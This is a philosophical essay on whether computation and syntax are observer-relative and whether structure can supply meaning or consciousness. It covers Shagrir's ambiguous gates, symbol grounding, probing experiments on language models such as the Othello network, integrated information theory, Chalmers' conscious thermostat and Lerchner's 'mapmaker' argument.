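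The engineer Ralph Slutz is credited with describing, in about 1950, an ambiguity in what a logic gate computes. A gate that uses only two ranges of voltage, and whose output is high only when both inputs are high, computes AND if high stands for "true" but OR if low does. Functions such as negation are not ambiguous in this way, because they stay the same when "true" and "false" are swapped. Only 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs have this property, and only about one in 65,000 of those with five.

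Slutz's gate supports Searle less than Shagrir's does. People can agree on which of its voltages count as the same symbol and disagree only about what the two symbols stand for. Müller makes a similar point about switches that one person interprets as doing logic and another as adding binary digits. He thinks the two people disagree about what the symbols represent, not about the syntax. But the two engineers with Shagrir's gate disagree about whether a low voltage and a medium voltage are the same symbol, which is a question of syntax.

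One could answer that both engineers have left something out, because the gate really computes a three-valued function. *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* holds that specifying how such a gate behaves at every voltage leaves nothing about it indeterminate, so we need not appeal to meaning. This seems right about the gate. The three-valued description entails that it computes AND under one grouping and OR under the other, and both are facts about the gate, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

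Shagrir accepts the three-valued description, but he doesn't think it saves the claim that the right program is enough for a mind. Defenders of this claim might say that only the most detailed program counts. He objects that a woman would then stop having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states where scientists had thought they had two.

Larger machines can be ambiguous too. Shagrir describes another gate, which outputs H if both inputs are H, L if at least one is L, and M otherwise. It computes AND under both groupings. In a chain that alternates this gate with the original one, every gate computes AND under one grouping, while under the other the gates alternate between AND and OR. Shagrir has no proof that this would work for a program complex enough for a mind, but he knows of no law of nature that rules it out. If it did work, the same hardware would run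 two such programs at once and, if running a program is enough for a mind, have two minds.

Chalmers is willing to accept that one lump of matter could have two minds, and gives the example of a powerful computer running two AI programs at once. This is easier to believe when the programs use different parts of the memory than when they share every voltage.

The physicist Cristinel Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, draws a conclusion closer to Searle's. He argues that a computer can't have an unambiguous thought even about a number, because what we take it to compute is our own convention. He thinks the convention looks objective only because we anchor it in the user interface. But screens and keyboards are physical, so if connecting them to a computer rules out some interpretations, what it computes isn't entirely a matter of convention. Shagrir's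 reply to a similar suggestion is that the ambiguity can spread to whatever we connect. If L leaves a robot's arm still, M moves it a little and H moves it a lot, we can still ask whether a slight movement counts as a movement.

### What this means for the dilemma

If syntax is objective, Searle can no longer say that computers process information only in the sense in which hurricanes do, because a computer running WordStar has a structure, independent of any observer, that a hurricane almost certainly lacks. He can still argue, as he did with the Chinese room in 1980, that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Neuroscientists would have to find out whether brains share any of this structure with computers.

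Searle would have a much shorter argument if syntax depended on an observer. Whether a woman understands a story can't depend on how somebody else chooses to describe her brain, since making that choice already takes a mind. If running a program did depend on such a choice, her understanding couldn't consist in running one, and Searle wouldn't need the Chinese room. He would have to reword his dilemma, however, because a computer considered by itself would have only voltages, as a hurricane has winds, and he could no longer say that it manipulates formal symbols.

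The gate supports a third answer, that syntax is objective but ambiguous. The facts about a machine determine which programs it runs, and it often runs more than one. This doesn't show that the wall or the hurricane computes, so it doesn't support Searle's list. But anyone who thinks that the right program is enough for a mind has to say which of a machine's programs count. Counting all of them may mean accepting extra minds, and counting only the most detailed one faces Shagrir's objection about neurons.

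Piccinini would decide which program a machine is running by looking at the machine's functions and its connections to its surroundings. Searle would object that functions depend on observers too. Even if he is wrong, the program alone would no longer be enough for a mind. Shagrir would decide by what the machine's states represent. But if we use meaning to decide which program a machine is running, we can't then use the program to explain where the meaning comes from.

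## Can structure alone supply meaning? Language models as a test

Even if a computer's syntax is a physical fact, as Chalmers argues, Searle would still hold that no amount of syntax is enough for meaning, as in his third axiom of 1990. Some philosophers think instead that having enough of the right structure gives a system meaningful states. In 1990 they could point to little more than small programs. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, offer a better test because engineers can train them on nothing but text.

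### Taking care of the syntax

John Haugeland summed up the formal approach to the mind in a motto: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". For example, anyone who follows the replacement rules for the marks a and b will get true results about even and odd numbers without thinking about numbers. Pocket calculators work on the same principle. The motto explains how a mechanism that responds only to shapes can give results that match the meanings of the marks, but it doesn't explain where those meanings come from, since the same marks fit positive and negative numbers equally well.

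According to *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024), Margaret Boden objects that Searle wrongly treats programs as pure syntax. She thinks a program's instructions have a "toehold in semantics" because they make a machine act, though this semantics is "not denotational, but causal". For example, an instruction to erase a 1 causes the machine to erase it rather than describing the erasure.

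Chalmers makes a related point with a parody, which Nunes and Antunes also report. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because it moves from recipes on paper to recipes that somebody has carried out, and Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same move with programs.

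Both are right that a running program has causal powers that a printed one lacks. But a cake is crumbly partly because of its butter and flour, and Searle thinks understanding depends on ingredients too. Even a thermostat has Boden's kind of meaning, since a closed contact causes a current as dependably as an instruction causes an erasure. The meaning she identifies also concerns the machine's own operations, whereas the story in the Chinese room was about a hamburger.

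### Rapaport's internal hamburger

William Rapaport has argued since 1988 that suitable manipulation of symbols is enough for understanding a language. His *Semantics as Syntax*, in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), goes as far as to claim that semantics is nothing but syntax. He calls symbols "marks", to avoid suggesting that they already mean something, and argues as follows:

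1. The syntax of a set of marks consists of their properties and their relations to one another.
2. Semantics consists of relations between two sets, such as words and what the words stand for.
3. We can combine the two sets into one larger set.
4. The relations between words and what they stand for are then relations within the larger set, so they belong to its syntax.

A woman's brain contains neurons that fire for the word "hamburger" and others that fire when she sees or smells a hamburger. Her brain links the word to this second group, which stands in for the hamburger. Rapaport thinks a computer could contain the same kind of link. Searle objects that the states a camera produces in a computer are just more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but replies that semantics works this way in people too.

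Rapaport also considers how we explain unfamiliar marks using familiar ones. If we explain the familiar ones using others, and so on, we must eventually reach marks that we understand without further explanation. He thinks we understand these only in the sense that we are used to manipulating them.

His example is a system with marks such as F0 and F3. One of its rules lets anyone who has both F3(A, B) and A add B. He then reveals that F3 means "if … then", F0 means "not", and the whole system is ordinary logic. A reader who had practised the rules long enough would already have been reasoning with "if".

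In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that structure may be all there is to the meaning of "and", "or" and perhaps "therefore", because these words don't refer to anything. That makes them more favourable examples for the view that structure alone can supply meaning than a word like "hamburger", which does refer to something.

Rapaport's fourth step works because he counts any relations among any objects as syntax, so even the world has a syntax. Searle used the word more narrowly, for the form of symbols and the rules that operate on that form. Two brains could contain the same relations among their neurons even if one had grown up near hamburgers and the other near plastic models of them. The marks inside them would have the same form, but it is natural to say that they would be about different things. Rapaport answers that a word has several kinds of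 meaning, only some of which are in the head. If so, internal relations supply only the kinds that are in the head. He also needs the word "suitable" in his original claim, because a thermostat has a syntax too in his broad sense.

### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

In 1990, Stevan Harnad named the difficulty with "hamburger" the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of how a system's symbols can have meaning in themselves, and not only for the people who interpret them. He illustrated it with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the learner knows no other language. Each word leads only to more shapes, and those lead to others, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. The shapes are meaningful to a Chinese reader, but for Harnad this meaning is "parasitic on the fact that the symbols have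 meaning for us", as Nunes and Antunes quote him.

A diligent learner could work out a great deal from the dictionary, such as that two words have nearly the same definition, or that one word appears in the definitions of many animals. Rapaport might say that she was getting used to Chinese, but she still couldn't pick out a horse in a field.

Harnad was less pessimistic than Searle. He thought designers could solve the problem by connecting symbols to neural networks that sort sensory input. In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels announced that his robot experiments had solved it. The robots had bodies and sensors, and once an experiment began, they used symbols to communicate about their surroundings without human help.

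Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asks for whom these robots' communication was a success. Their designers had decided what counted as success, and he thinks no use of a symbol is right or wrong for the robots themselves unless they have goals. Goals alone aren't enough, because in his view plants have goals but no semantics. His objection suggests that Harnad's learner needs both a view of the field and something that makes it a mistake to call a cow a horse.

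### The octopus

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called a vector. During training, it predicts the next word in a text, and a learning procedure adjusts the model to make the correct word more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) adds that a word's vector also depends on the sentence around it, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

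These vectors differ from the symbols in the Chinese room, whose shapes are arbitrary. But they come from text alone, and the network transforms them by arithmetic that doesn't depend on what anything means. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think Harnad's problem arises again, in a form they call the vector grounding problem.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is very good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders.

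The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send the sort of praise her friend used to send. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus has no idea what to reply, since it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

*Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) treats the octopus as a more recent version of the Chinese room. But Searle stipulated that his room gives perfect answers, whereas the octopus fails. That failure has turned out to be a poor prediction about machines, since language models now give usable advice about bears and sticks, perhaps because they learn from hundreds of billions of words, while the octopus overheard only two people. Bender and Koller can still say that good advice doesn't prove that the model's words mean anything to it. To make progress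 on that, we have to look at what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

### Colours, cities and a ring of four

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several experiments in which the vectors of language models matched the structure of things outside language. One team found that vectors for cities contained some information about their map coordinates. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few colour words with the numbers that computer screens use for them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. The largest model, GPT-3, then did well at giving the numbers for colour words not in the examples. A third team compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images and found that fairly simple mathematical mappings could convert the vectors of one kind into those of the other.

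These results seriously challenge the view that text carries no information about the world. People say "red" and "orange" in similar contexts partly because the colours look alike, and a network can recover some of that likeness from the words. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has suggested that matching word vectors with image vectors could help solve the grounding problem. Eichholtz disputes this in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023).

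One reason for doubt is that matching structures are too easy to find. Suppose a network has four states arranged in a ring, so that each has two neighbours. The ring matches the four points of the compass, but also the four seasons and the four corners of a table. Even if we know that it is about the compass, we can pair the states with the points in 24 ways, and 8 of these keep neighbours together, so the ring's structure doesn't determine which state is north.

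A larger and less regular structure would rule out more pairings. But the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, if we can choose the relations freely. Four coins in a drawer form a ring if we pick the right pairs and call them neighbours. So we need a reason beyond the ring structure itself to favour nearness on the compass over a relation we invented for coins.

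Patel and Pavlick drew small grids in text characters and showed models a few examples of which position went with "left", "right" or "east". GPT-3 could then handle new grids, and even worlds in which every direction had been rotated. This is good evidence that it had learned how directions relate to one another. But the same relations fit both the normal world and the rotated one, so the model needed the examples to determine which way was east.

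### A network that learned Othello

Researchers can match a network's vectors with maps or colours without showing that the network uses the match. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues designed an experiment with the board game Othello to test for both the match and its use. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours of the discs on the board.

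The researchers trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million lists of randomly chosen legal moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of the total. On games with that opening, this copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

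They then trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the activity inside the main network. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. A probe can learn some regularities on its own, so the researchers also applied probes to an untrained copy of the network, where they were wrong 26% of the time. Most of the information about the board must therefore have come from the main network's training.

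A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it, just as an observer can work out the temperature from the length of a metal fence even though the fence doesn't use that information. To test for use, the researchers changed the network's activity in the middle of a calculation so that a probe would detect, for example, a white disc instead of a black one. They made 1,000 such changes and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, against 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't just continuing familiar lists of moves.

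Simple probes, which only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, did badly at first. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that they work well if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether it is black or white. The network had learned this more convenient distinction instead of the one the first researchers had looked for, which was their own.

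In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello network to output whole boards. Some of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. Perhaps the network's states represent positions only in as much detail as the next move requires. They also trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but when they adapted it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law.

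Li's edits and Vafa's tests are compatible. The edits show that some of the network's states match the board well enough to govern the next move. They don't show that the network contains a complete board, or that "there is a white disc here" describes a state better than "this move is allowed". Dretske faced the same problem with his rat, whose brain state could have represented the light or the food. But in Othello, researchers can test some of the alternatives by finding boards where one description is true and the other is false.

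### Can a network's states be wrong?

A state that merely matches something can't be wrong about it, since a poor match for one thing may be a good match for another. The peer-reviewed version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) therefore doesn't rely on structure alone and adopts two conditions from theories like Dretske's and Millikan's. A state must stand in the right informational and causal relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

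A model trained on text has never come into direct contact with enriched uranium. Neither have most people, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people can still think about it, because they have heard or read about it from others, who in turn learned about it from somebody who had worked with it. A language model is another link in this chain, and it depends on people for its connection with uranium, much as a schoolchild depends on teachers.

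The comparison is only partly fair, because the schoolchild has touched other metals and can use what she knows of them to understand what she is told. A model depends entirely on testimony, which Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on The Brains Blog, call a substantial difference from living things.

The other condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next word. If many people write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that predicts those words has performed this function, even though the claim is false. It has failed only if it also has the function of producing true statements.

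Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning can add this function. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers give it questions and collect several answers to each. Human workers rank the answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. The developers use the rankings to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. States that lead to accurate answers survive this process partly because of what they carry information about. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed at something it was selected to do.

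This argument doesn't establish that the function of the model's states is to produce truths. The workers can reward only what they take to be true, so a convincing false answer scores as well as a true one, and the function could instead be to produce whatever the workers will accept. The frog's snap at a small dark thing raised the same difficulty. Millikan could reply that the developers keep using fine-tuning because true answers are useful, much as frogs kept snapping because flies are nourishing. But that reply appeals to the developers' purposes, which a theory of original intentionality was supposed to do without.

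Schüle doubts that fine-tuning makes much difference to meaning. He argues that it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. As evidence, he cites models that could do similar things with language before developers introduced fine-tuning. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't require fine-tuning to create new states. On a theory like Millikan's, an old state can acquire a function if a selection process preserves it for a new reason.

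They are more cautious about models that have only learned to predict. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, notes that they allow some of these models to be grounded in limited domains. Othello is one such domain. Training rewarded the network only for predicting moves, but tracking the board was a good way to predict them, so training selected states that tracked it. If a state matches the wrong board and the network proposes an illegal move, the state is wrong by the standard used to select it.

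Coelho Mollo and Millière also reach a surprising conclusion about CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions. They conclude that it isn't grounded, because nothing in its training gave its states a function that concerns the world beyond the pictures and words. It is hard to see why they exclude CLIP. Captions go with pictures largely because they are true of what the pictures show, much as lists of moves depend on the board. If predicting moves can select states that track the board, matching captions might select states that track dogs.

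The case for meaning is easier to make for robots that learn by acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of bodily movement together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that succeed. Attaching a language model to a robot that was separately programmed to walk would not give the model states preserved for that reason.

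### More than a thermostat?

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Such a controller is like a thermostat but more complex. He wrote that people judge what counts as success in both cases.

Dretske's distinction between the thermostat and the rat gives one answer. An engineer chose the thermostat's metal strip for its job, but nobody chose which of the Othello network's states would track a given square, and Li and his colleagues had to search for them afterwards. These states came to control the output because of what they carried information about, whatever anyone believed. People did decide what the network would be trained to do, but an experimenter also decided what the rat would be rewarded for, and Dretske still credited the rat with a representation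 of its own.

The analogy fails in one respect, because food keeps the rat alive, whereas a network gains nothing from a correct prediction. Anyone who agrees with Müller that meaning requires goals will consider this difference decisive. For Dretske and Millikan, meaning depends on whether a process of selection took place, and training may count as one.

Language models also differ from a thermostat in how much variation in their input they can ignore. A bimetal strip responds only to its own temperature. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's Claude models for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features became active in all three languages, although the words had nothing in common. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.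 The output therefore depended on features that stayed the same when the language changed.

In 2025, another Anthropic team, led by Wes Gurnee, studied a more modest ability, predicting line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. A model can do this even though it receives words rather than letters, without an image of the page. The researchers found states that tracked the number of characters so far on the line. By editing these states, they showed that the model used them to determine whether the next word would fit. They also found strings of characters that disrupted the count and made the model predict the break incorrectly.

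McCarthy's candle fools a thermostat in much the same way, so fooling a mechanism doesn't by itself prove that it has misrepresented anything. But the line-counting states clearly separate the count from what the model does with it, whereas in a bimetal thermostat the position of the contact is both the measurement and the command. Researchers can find the model's count, compare it with the actual number of characters, and see whether a bad prediction came from a wrong count or from misusing a correct one.

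However, a line of text isn't a distant object, and "small" isn't an object at all. A defender of Burge could say that these experiments show a model tracking features of text that stay the same when the wording changes, which is less than tracking a woman as she walks away. The experiments on cities come closer, but finding coordinates with a probe doesn't show that the model uses them to answer questions.

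### Meaning to whom?

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the only kind of grounding that matters here is a representation's direct connection with what it refers to. Connections with images or other words only link one representation to another. But he argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

Other critics locate the source of meaning in speakers' intentions rather than in a history of selection. According to *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, most expressions have several possible meanings, and only the speaker's intentions settle which one applies. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. On this view, language models lack the necessary attitudes, so their words mean nothing. The argument is strongest against taking a chatbot's sentences as assertions. It is less effective against Coelho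 Mollo and Millière, who begin with internal states. A speaker's intention to talk about rivers is itself a state with content, and it can't get that content from a further intention.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann thinks the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. As Gvoždiak reports, he holds that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, not from a link between each word and a thing. Those norms leave traces in the texts people write, so a model can in principle learn them.

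Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also starts from norms but reaches the opposite conclusion. People decide whether a model's answer is correct and are responsible for what they do with it. To make a claim in the full sense, a speaker must be someone others can challenge and hold to account, and a model lacks that standing however capable it becomes.

He applies this to experiments in which the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and then asked the model about its own state. The model could sometimes report the insertion, though very unreliably. Fenoglio thinks even perfect reports would show only that one internal state had caused another. He says no evidence about behaviour could meet his standard, because it concerns a position in a practice rather than an ability. This is a coherent account of what it takes to make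 a claim, but it would be too strict as an account of representation, since a monkey's leopard alarm can be false even though we don't hold the monkey to account for it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't arguing that language models understand anything. If they are right, a computer's states can be about uranium and mistaken about it, although nothing in the computer grasps what uranium is. Coelho Mollo and Millière also leave open which thing has these states, since a modern system may combine a language model with a memory, a search engine and other tools. The contents of these states may also differ from human concepts, as the Othello network's division of discs into "mine" and "theirs" suggests.

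Searle could run the Othello network by hand. He would multiply and add long lists of numbers and pass out the code for a move, without finding out that there was a board. If an experimenter secretly altered some of his numbers halfway through, he would pass out a move that suited a different board position. So the numbers carried information about the board and controlled the move, even though he couldn't tell. Searle would say that the same was true of his memorised rule book. Defenders of the systems reply would say that he was once again looking for the meaning in himself rather than in the whole system.

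Which of them is right depends on what the dilemma's second premise demands. If intentionality requires only states that are about something, can be wrong about it, and guide what a system does, then a trained network may well process information on the semantic reading. That still wouldn't show that structure alone is enough, because Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a history that a network with identical numbers assembled by accident would lack, as Swampman does. If intentionality also requires that the states mean something to the system itself, no probe or edit has yet tested whether they do.

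## Does the dilemma also apply to theories of consciousness?

There is something it is like to taste a hamburger, and philosophers call this consciousness, or experience. In his 1980 paper, Searle wrote about understanding and said little about experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that Searle later made clear that he meant the Chinese room argument to cover consciousness too.

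By 2013, some neuroscientists were explaining consciousness itself as a kind of information. Searle criticized one of them, Christof Koch, in a January 2013 review of Koch's book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist* for The New York Review of Books.

### One bit of consciousness

Koch's book defends the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Searle objected mainly that information depends on observers. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes his distinction between mountains, which exist whatever anybody thinks, and money or marriage, which exist only relative to observers. He thought a computer's states also carry information only because a conscious person attributes it to them. If so, anyone who explains consciousness by information has already assumed conscious observers.

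Koch and Tononi replied in The New York Review of Books that they agreed with Searle that Shannon information depends on an observer. They said their theory uses a different kind of information, "differences that make a difference" to a system from its own perspective. Both sides conceded the point about Shannon information too quickly, since the corroded thermostat contact carries 0.53 bits about the room regardless of who is looking. But Shannon's measure applies to any two things that vary together, so it doesn't identify one system as the owner of the information. Tononi instead measures how a system affects itself.

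His formula has changed several times and is extremely hard to calculate for anything large, but a simplified version conveys the idea. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, each of which can be on or off, and all their states are equally likely. The system's present state gives a certain number of bits about its next state. A cut replaces one part's influence on the other with random noise, in one direction only, which can reduce that number. The system's score is the number of bits lost in the least damaging cut.

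| System | Rule | Bits about its next state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate memories | A keeps its state, B keeps its state | 2 | 0 |
| Chain | A copies something outside, B copies A | 1 | 0 |
| Loop | A copies B, B copies A | 2 | 1 |

In the chain, B has no influence on A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing, whereas in the loop a cut in either direction loses something. Tononi's own measure, Φ (the Greek letter phi), is far more elaborate, but it also depends on what a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately.

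In 2008, Tononi wrote that even a two-state photodiode, an electronic component that responds to light, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". In a 2014 version of the theory, he and his colleagues described a "minimally conscious photodiode", in which a light detector and a second element send signals to each other. Under that version, a system that passes signals in only one direction counts as unconscious, however cleverly it behaves. So does a bimetal thermostat, if it is treated as a strip that moves a contact, because its signals pass in only one direction.

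Searle thought that the conscious photodiode refuted the theory. He said that the photodiode by itself knows nothing, and that its information exists only for a conscious observer who knows what it does. He said the same of Koch's other examples, including smartphones and protons. The claim that information depends on an observer is hard to defend for the loop, because anyone can switch A on and see whether B follows, and swapping the names "on" and "off" doesn't change Φ. An observer does have to decide what counts as a part, but Tononi's rule is to use whichever parts and timescale give the highest Φ.

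Searle's other objection, which he called the deepest, doesn't depend on observers. Even if Koch and Tononi could define integrated information in purely physical terms, they would still have to explain why a system that has it should feel anything.

Koch and Tononi start from experience, which they say is always unified and differs in a particular way from countless other possible experiences. They infer that whatever produces it must be integrated and informative. But even if every conscious system is integrated, some integrated systems might not be conscious. Their supporters also point out that the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, arranged in largely separate modules, yet people can lose it and remain conscious. This is some evidence that integration matters in a brain, but not much evidence about whether two elements joined in a loop are conscious.

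The original dilemma doesn't quite apply to Koch and Tononi's theory, because their notion of information doesn't depend on an observer and doesn't cover everything with inputs and outputs. But they lack a reason to believe that this notion is the right one.

### The loop is in and the computer is out

Integrated information theory attributes some consciousness to a photodiode, but Tononi and Koch argued in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. Φ depends on the causal connections among the machine's physical parts, and changing the program doesn't change how the transistors are wired. Each transistor directly affects only a few others, so on their analysis the machine divides into many tiny systems, each with at most a trace of consciousness. The same program might accompany a rich experience in a machine wired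 more like a brain.

Koch subtitled his 2019 book *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed* (reviewed in Times Higher Education's *The Feeling of Life Itself*). According to Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, he also doubts that anyone could upload a mind to a computer. He and Searle therefore agree that a simulated brain needn't be conscious.

Searle disagrees with Koch and Tononi about how widespread consciousness is. Searle wrote in his review that consciousness can't spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there has to be a point where one person's consciousness ends and another's begins. Koch quoted this with approval in *Romantic Reductionist* (Santa Barbara Independent, 2013) as one of the two major flaws in panpsychism, the view that everything physical has a mental aspect. He and Tononi say that a system is conscious only if its integrated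 information is at a local maximum. Two people's brains each qualify, but the two people together don't, and neither does the United States. The theory predicts that if surgeons joined two brains closely enough, one consciousness would replace the two.

This rule settles where one consciousness ends and another begins, but it doesn't answer Searle's complaint, because it doesn't make consciousness rare. It also allows some surprising things to be highly conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that he had objected that a circuit for a standard method of correcting errors in data would, if built large enough, be vastly more conscious than any person. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal accepting that a large, regular grid of simple elements would be conscious, an implication Aaronson had meant as a refutation.

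In integrated information theory, whether a system is conscious depends on facts about that system, as Searle demanded in 1980. But the theory classifies more systems as conscious than he would allow. It excludes the bimetal thermostat, but may include a device with one more wire.

### What is it like to be a thermostat?

Chalmers asked this question in chapter 8 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), while exploring the idea that information has both a physical and an experienced aspect. Under this idea, wherever a physical system has information, there is an experience with a matching structure. A thermostat that can heat, cool or do nothing has three relevant states, so it might have three simple experiences.

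He suggested imagining a visual field that is all black, all grey or all white, but added that even this overstates the thermostat's experience, since a visual field has a shape and our experience of grey is fairly rich. The thermostat would have no thoughts or sense of itself, and its experience would probably be unlike any of ours.

Chalmers knew that most readers would find this absurd, and he gave several reasons to take it seriously. Experience presumably becomes simpler as we move from people through mice, fish and slugs to very simple networks, and he saw no obvious point at which it would stop. The simplest kind of experience might well belong to something with the simplest kind of perception. He also argued that anyone who calls the idea crazy should be able to name a property that experience obviously requires and thermostats lack, and he couldn't find one. Looking inside a thermostat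 and seeing no room for experience doesn't show that it has none, because we don't see any experience when we look inside a brain either.

The argument from the series is the weakest of these. Water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid until it freezes, and consciousness might also begin at a threshold, even if nobody yet knows where. It is also odd for the series to stop at a thermostat, since a rock expands when it warms and shrinks when it cools, and so has physical states that affect what happens next. Chalmers replies that a rock may contain information without being a single subject of experience, but he then needs a further rule, like Tononi's, about which information belongs together.

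Searle's challenge to name the missing property is a better argument. Philosophers have proposed many candidates, including learning and perceptual constancy, to explain why thermostats have no beliefs, but it isn't obvious that a creature must learn to feel pain.

Searle reviewed the book in 1997 and treated the conscious thermostat as grounds for rejecting the theory. In their exchange of letters about the review, Chalmers complained that Searle's own claim, that brains cause consciousness, states the problem without solving it, because it doesn't say which properties of the brain do this or by what laws. Searle asked Koch and Tononi why such a system should feel anything, and the same question applies to his own view. He can fairly reply that we know brains are conscious but don't know that photodiodes are. Chalmers was tentative about the thermostat, writing that he was much less confident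 of panpsychism than of his main argument, that physics can't explain consciousness.

Chalmers also thinks that a computer with the same fine-grained organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. He is therefore open to consciousness in both the thermostat and a suitable computer. Tononi, however, allows it in the loop but thinks the computer would have at most traces of it.

### The small network argument

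Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued in *Consciousness and the Small Network Argument* (2007) that, for many theories of consciousness, one can design a network of just a few neurons that meets every condition the theory sets. Either this network is conscious, which almost nobody believes, or the theory has left something out. Their argument challenges the many theorists who would say that Searle's dilemma doesn't concern them because their theories require something much more complicated than a thermostat.

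It is easy to see how such networks would work:

- Some theorists say that processing becomes conscious when later stages feed signals back to earlier ones. Two neurons that excite each other do this.
- Higher-order theorists say that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A third neuron could fire exactly when the first two are active.
- Global workspace theorists say that information is conscious when it becomes available to many specialised processes at once. One neuron could send its signal to four others, each of which controls a different muscle.

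A theorist could accept the result, as Tononi does, or say that four receivers are too few. If she gives the second answer, she has to explain why any particular number is enough, and it is hard to see how adding one more neuron of the same kind could produce experience where there was none.

Another reply is that the theory was only ever about people and similar animals. It identifies which processes are conscious in a creature already known to be conscious, much as a medical account of fever applies to patients and not to everything hot. This is reasonable, but anyone who gives this reply can't then apply the theory to computers. Schwitzgebel mentions that Stanislas Dehaene, a leading global workspace theorist, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. Anyone who accepts that argument has to explain why five neurons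 aren't conscious.

The remaining option is to add conditions. For example, a higher-order theorist could insist that the third neuron doesn't represent the other two, because it can't be wrong about them in the way that Dretske or Burge requires. This may well be the best reply, but the theory of consciousness would then depend on a theory of representation, and the small network argument would apply again to whatever conditions that theory includes.

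### Lerchner's mapmaker

In 2026, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argued that no program could produce consciousness, whatever conditions it met. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he states that the paper doesn't reflect his employer's views. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes in a computer are continuous. They count as computation only when somebody sorts them into a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1.
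2. Only a being with experiences can do this, because it needs concepts, and it forms concepts by picking out what its experiences have in common.
3. Consciousness therefore has to exist before computation does, so computation can't produce it.

Lerchner calls the being that does the sorting a "mapmaker". He grants that a transistor may settle at 5 volts on its own, but says it takes a mapmaker to treat this state as a 1. One sequence of voltages could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a series of stock-market prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one of these over the others. He concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness without producing it, just as a computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose.

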